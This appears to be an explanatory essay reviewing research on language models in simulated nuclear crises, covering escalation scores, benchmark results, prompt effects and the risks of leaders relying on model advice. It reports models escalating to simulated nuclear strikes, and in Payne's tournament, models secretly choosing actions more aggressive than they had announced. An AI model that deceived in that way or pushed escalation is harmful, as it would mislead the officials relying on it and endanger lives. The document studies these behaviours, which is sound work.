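In a crisis like the one off Taiwan, the incident channel may be more useful than the pledge. After a misfire, American officials would need to persuade Beijing within hours that nobody had ordered the attack. A telephone call would help, but a government planning a larger attack would also say the first one was unauthorized. Switching off the system where Chinese forces could see the effect, or pulling the ships back, would be more convincing because either step would leave the Americans more exposed.

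## What language models recommend in simulated crises

After a misfire like the one off Taiwan, officials would have only hours to judge what the other side will do next, and some might ask a language model. There is no public evidence that any government lets a model decide on the use of nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision.

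A model can still influence a person's decision. If an aide asks a model for possible responses and it tends to include a nuclear threat, the president may see that threat on a list of options without knowing where it came from. In Weiner's survey experiment, adding one option to such a list changed what people chose. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that people may come to rely on a model so heavily that they carry out its proposals with little thought. The model would then in effect be making the decisions.

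### The studies of 2024

In each simulation, Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model run eight imaginary countries for 14 days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and no conflict. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

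All five models escalated early on, even without an initial conflict, and none became significantly more peaceful over the two weeks. In the simulations that began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear attacks in these simulations. Such attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and 7 per cent of those by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

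In one case, GPT-3.5 proposed a full nuclear attack on a country that had just acquired nuclear weapons, to remove the threat and establish its own dominance. This was closer to preventive war than to preemption, because nothing in the model's output suggested that an attack was expected soon.

Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the same Taiwan wargame as their 48 teams of human experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine. These counts include every action for which a statistical test found no difference between the model and the humans. With 48 human teams, the test could miss fairly large differences, so the real agreement was probably lower.

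All three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets for a person to shoot at. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation. Protecting American lives came first on that list, and the model may have given it too much weight.

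Telling the models that every player was a "strict pacifist", or that every player was an "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change their choices. The discussions the models wrote for the imaginary players also contained little disagreement, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". A leader who asked one of these models to argue first as a dove and then as a hawk might have received much the same advice twice. Newer models may be better at arguing from different positions, but these results are a reason to test whether they are.

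### Payne's tournament

The best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent's signals and its own judgment. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

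The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population. They were given descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne assigned them, which ran from −95 to 1,000. The nuclear level began with announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When a model chose an action at that level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an "accident" would turn it into something more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew that the more severe action was unintended.

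| Model | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | Reached 1,000 | Average gap between opponent's action and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | −6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | −55 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | +43 points |

#### What the 95 per cent counts

In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. The figure led to headlines such as Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

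A score of 450 stands for a nuclear strike on a military target, but two of the higher scores stand for threats. A score of 850 means targeting major cities and demanding surrender, and 950 means a final warning. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If nobody used one later in those games, the number of games with actual nuclear use falls to 17 of 21, or 81 per cent, which is still extremely high.

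Accidents also affected the count. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated the action it had chosen. It had chosen 950 in one game and 725, a campaign of several tactical strikes, in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war.

#### Three different players

Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, which built trust, but at middle levels of escalation 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time at every level of escalation.

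In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. It kept predicting more restraint than its opponents showed, which Payne calls an optimism bias. In games with a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six out of eight.

This resembles the effect of hurry that Rathbun and colleagues found in people, but the mechanism must be different because the deadline limited the number of turns in the game, not the model's time to think. A side that was behind near the end had nothing to gain by waiting, so escalating may just have been a response to the rules. The deadline games also had different scenarios, some of them about national survival, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

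One of those stories, about preemption, told the language model that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that hesitating meant annihilation. In the threshold model, this puts q, the chance of attack, close to 1 and makes D, the loss from being struck first, very large, which strongly favors striking first. Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn of its game against GPT-5.2. Claude, playing against Gemini, began with restraint because the intelligence was uncertain and acting on it might cause the war it was supposed to avoid.

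### Did the game reward escalation?

Payne's rules favoured aggression. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities gained little territory until either side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides another reason to use one. Payne finds it "somewhat alarming" that no model chose any of the eight concessions, but these rules make that less surprising.

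In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) tried a game with fewer such incentives. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. When the players set their own aims, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, but without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

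League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions, but say that a few runs of each version can't establish this. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write any move instead of choosing from a menu, and they don't know which difference mattered. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) defends menus on the grounds that real crisis simulations also have fixed roles and limited actions.

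Even if League and Dawson are right, their conclusion is not very reassuring. A government that consulted a model in a crisis would tell it the government's objectives, and avoiding war is rarely the only one. If a model becomes dangerous once it has an objective, it may be dangerous in ordinary use.

Payne answers the objection that he primed his models with Cold War history by arguing that some history is desirable, because models need a recognisable crisis to reason about. Each model also played both countries, and the three behaved very differently with the same briefings, so the briefings didn't determine everything. But because all three models received them, we can't tell how much the briefings raised escalation overall. To find that out, Payne would have to run the same games with neutral briefings and a scoring rule that sometimes rewards backing down.

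#### Who decides what happened

In the 2024 simulations by Rivera and colleagues, a separate language model summarised the consequences of each day's actions, and the countries based their next moves on these summaries. If the model described a naval exercise as a grave provocation, the countries might escalate because of the wording. The researchers used GPT-3.5 for the summaries in every simulation and did not expect this choice to affect the results much. Payne avoided the problem by using fixed rules to calculate the outcomes of actions, but those rules introduced the incentive to escalate.

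#### What the models have read

Rivera and colleagues suggested that models escalate because scholars have written more about how wars escalate than about how they calm down. Panda and Reddie (2026) develop this argument in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials voice their doubts in private meetings, and records of those meetings are not in the models' training data.

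This is plausible, and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues provides some indirect support. In a sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, so the models evidently do repeat public doctrine. But nobody has trained otherwise identical models on different strategic literature and compared their choices. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base also suggests that later training can matter at least as much as the text a model was first trained on.

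Panda and Reddie raise a more basic objection, that treating games between models as wargames is a category error. A wargame is a way to study human judgment, and a game with only models provides data about models. Payne is more hopeful about using models to study strategy, but he too says they need calibrating against human reasoning first. The objection is a good reason not to predict a president's behaviour from these games. It matters less for predicting what advice a president might get, since that does depend on how the models behave.

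### The same question, five times

Jensen and colleagues, a team from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked models single questions without invented histories or scoring rules. Their benchmark's 151 scenarios cover crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

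The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers to the crisis questions. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

This result differs from Payne's partly because the two studies count nuclear use differently. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If players used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of those decisions, independently each time, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. Payne's figure is still much higher, and his briefings and scoring may explain much of the remaining gap.

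The models' answers were often inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, two aides who each ask it once will get conflicting advice 32 per cent of the time, and an aide who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one nuclear recommendation. Groups in the European Leadership Network's workshop welcomed AI output that agreed with them, so an official who already favours a threat might keep asking until the model recommends one.

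A model can be consistent and still unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other.

#### Which country, which words, which language

The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although the questions were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because the two states have different strategies and the benchmark has no correct answers. The benchmark also has no human answers, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent.

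Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect. In scenarios with a strategic strike, these sentences significantly increased nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using any of these results to rank models by their fitness for nuclear advice.

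*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports larger effects of wording. Touchent had nine models advise a country that could destroy a rival without risk of retaliation, in what the prompt described as an academic game. When the country was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate for the English prompt to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent.

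Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Touchent suggests that Japanese changes the decision only for models that were already less likely to launch, perhaps because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. This explanation is a guess, since Touchent could not inspect the training data. Given these figures, a model tested in one language may give an ally's staff different advice in another.

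### Prompts that reduce escalation

Small changes in wording can make a model more or less warlike. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. They reasoned that simple measures that reduced escalation in this model should also work on better ones.

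Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, cut violent escalation by more than 80 per cent. So did prompting the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. Average escalation scores, which also count milder actions, fell by 48 per cent with the lower temperature and by 57 per cent with the writing prompt. A prompt to balance objectives against risks reduced these scores by 28 per cent, and 50 words of advice from the research literature reduced them by only 8 per cent.

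Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the escalation in earlier studies was easy to avoid. But they tested one model, with ten runs per measure, and tension still grew over the 14 days, though more slowly. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always recommends restraint would score well on this test, but an official facing a real invasion might soon stop consulting it.

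Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely answer even more likely. This helps if that answer is mild, as it apparently was for Mistral-7B, but if it is a strike, a low temperature could make the model recommend one almost every time. The reflection prompt has a different weakness because a government can leave it out or ask the model to reflect on the dangers of looking weak.

### Forecasts as advice

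A leader who would never ask a model whether to strike might still ask it what the enemy will do. The answer could raise q above the leader's threshold for striking.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be, and Gemini overestimated it. A government that relied on GPT-5.2 might be too relaxed, while one that relied on Gemini might prepare to preempt an attack that nobody had planned. Claude was more accurate than either, with almost no average bias, but it too failed to predict GPT-5.2's late escalation. In one game Claude wrote that desperation might push GPT-5.2 to escalate to the nuclear level, but predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities, and won. The models were predicting the behavior of other language models, so their forecasts can't show how well any of the three would predict a human government.

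Repeating a simulation many times can make its output look more reliable than it is. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes an analyst who runs a model hundreds of times through imagined wars between the United States and China. The analyst says the aim is exploration, not prediction. But a president who hears that 300 of 500 runs ended in a Chinese attack may well take this as a 60 per cent chance of one. More runs give a better measure of what the model tends to write without correcting that tendency. If two ministries consult the same model, their agreement adds little evidence.

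### Words that sound afraid

Models in these games often write as if they were frightened or furious. In Payne's tournament, Gemini threatened the other side's cities and wrote, "we either win together or perish together." Such a statement is weaker evidence of rage or desperation from a model than from a human leader. Payne's briefings described one of the leaders as dramatic, unpredictable and prone to bravado, and a model playing that role well would write such lines whether or not it felt anything.

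A model's words can still help predict its decision. In 30 English runs of Touchent's unnecessary-strike scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in one of the 13 where its reasoning included moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent notes that this doesn't show the moral language caused the restraint, because the model produces the reasoning and the decision together. The pattern is even weaker evidence of compassion. The same caution applies to fear. Researchers can induce fear in people separately from the danger, but none of these studies attempted anything comparable with a model.

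Payne points out that it could be dangerous for AI advisers to lack emotion, though people often recommend them for this reason. Fear of nuclear war helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and models may reason about nuclear war without horror. In the threshold model, dread of war raises C, the expected cost of striking, so an adviser without that dread might recommend a strike sooner. Payne acknowledges that this is speculation. He also suggests that models may have absorbed some emotional biases from human language.

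A model's wording could affect the person who reads it, whether or not the model feels anything. A model might summarise the same intelligence as "every moment of delay increases the danger" or "the attack may come later this week", and the first is more likely to alarm a tired president.

### Has anyone tested the advice on people?

No published study seems to have tested how a language model's recommendations change what leaders choose in a crisis. The experiments on human trust in AI mostly used warnings, labels or targets, and in most of the experiments in this section, no human made the decisions. Jensen and colleagues leave the question to future work.

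Some exercises now put people and language models in the same game. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes one from November 2025, in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis. The exercise tested whether the AI made a credible opponent, so it did not measure the effect of AI advice. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in a CIA journal, describes wargames in which AI assistants help players make decisions. Players can comment on what works, but measuring how the assistants affect their choices would also require players with no assistant or a different one.

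To test whether a model's advice changes decisions, an experiment could give many teams the same crisis and have each write down its preferred response. Some teams would then read a model's case for striking, some would read its case for waiting, and the rest would get no advice, before they all decided again. If most teams kept their original plans, the models' leanings would matter less than headlines suggest. But advice might affect a divided cabinet much more than a united one, so the researchers would need to record how much the members of each team agreed before any advice was given.
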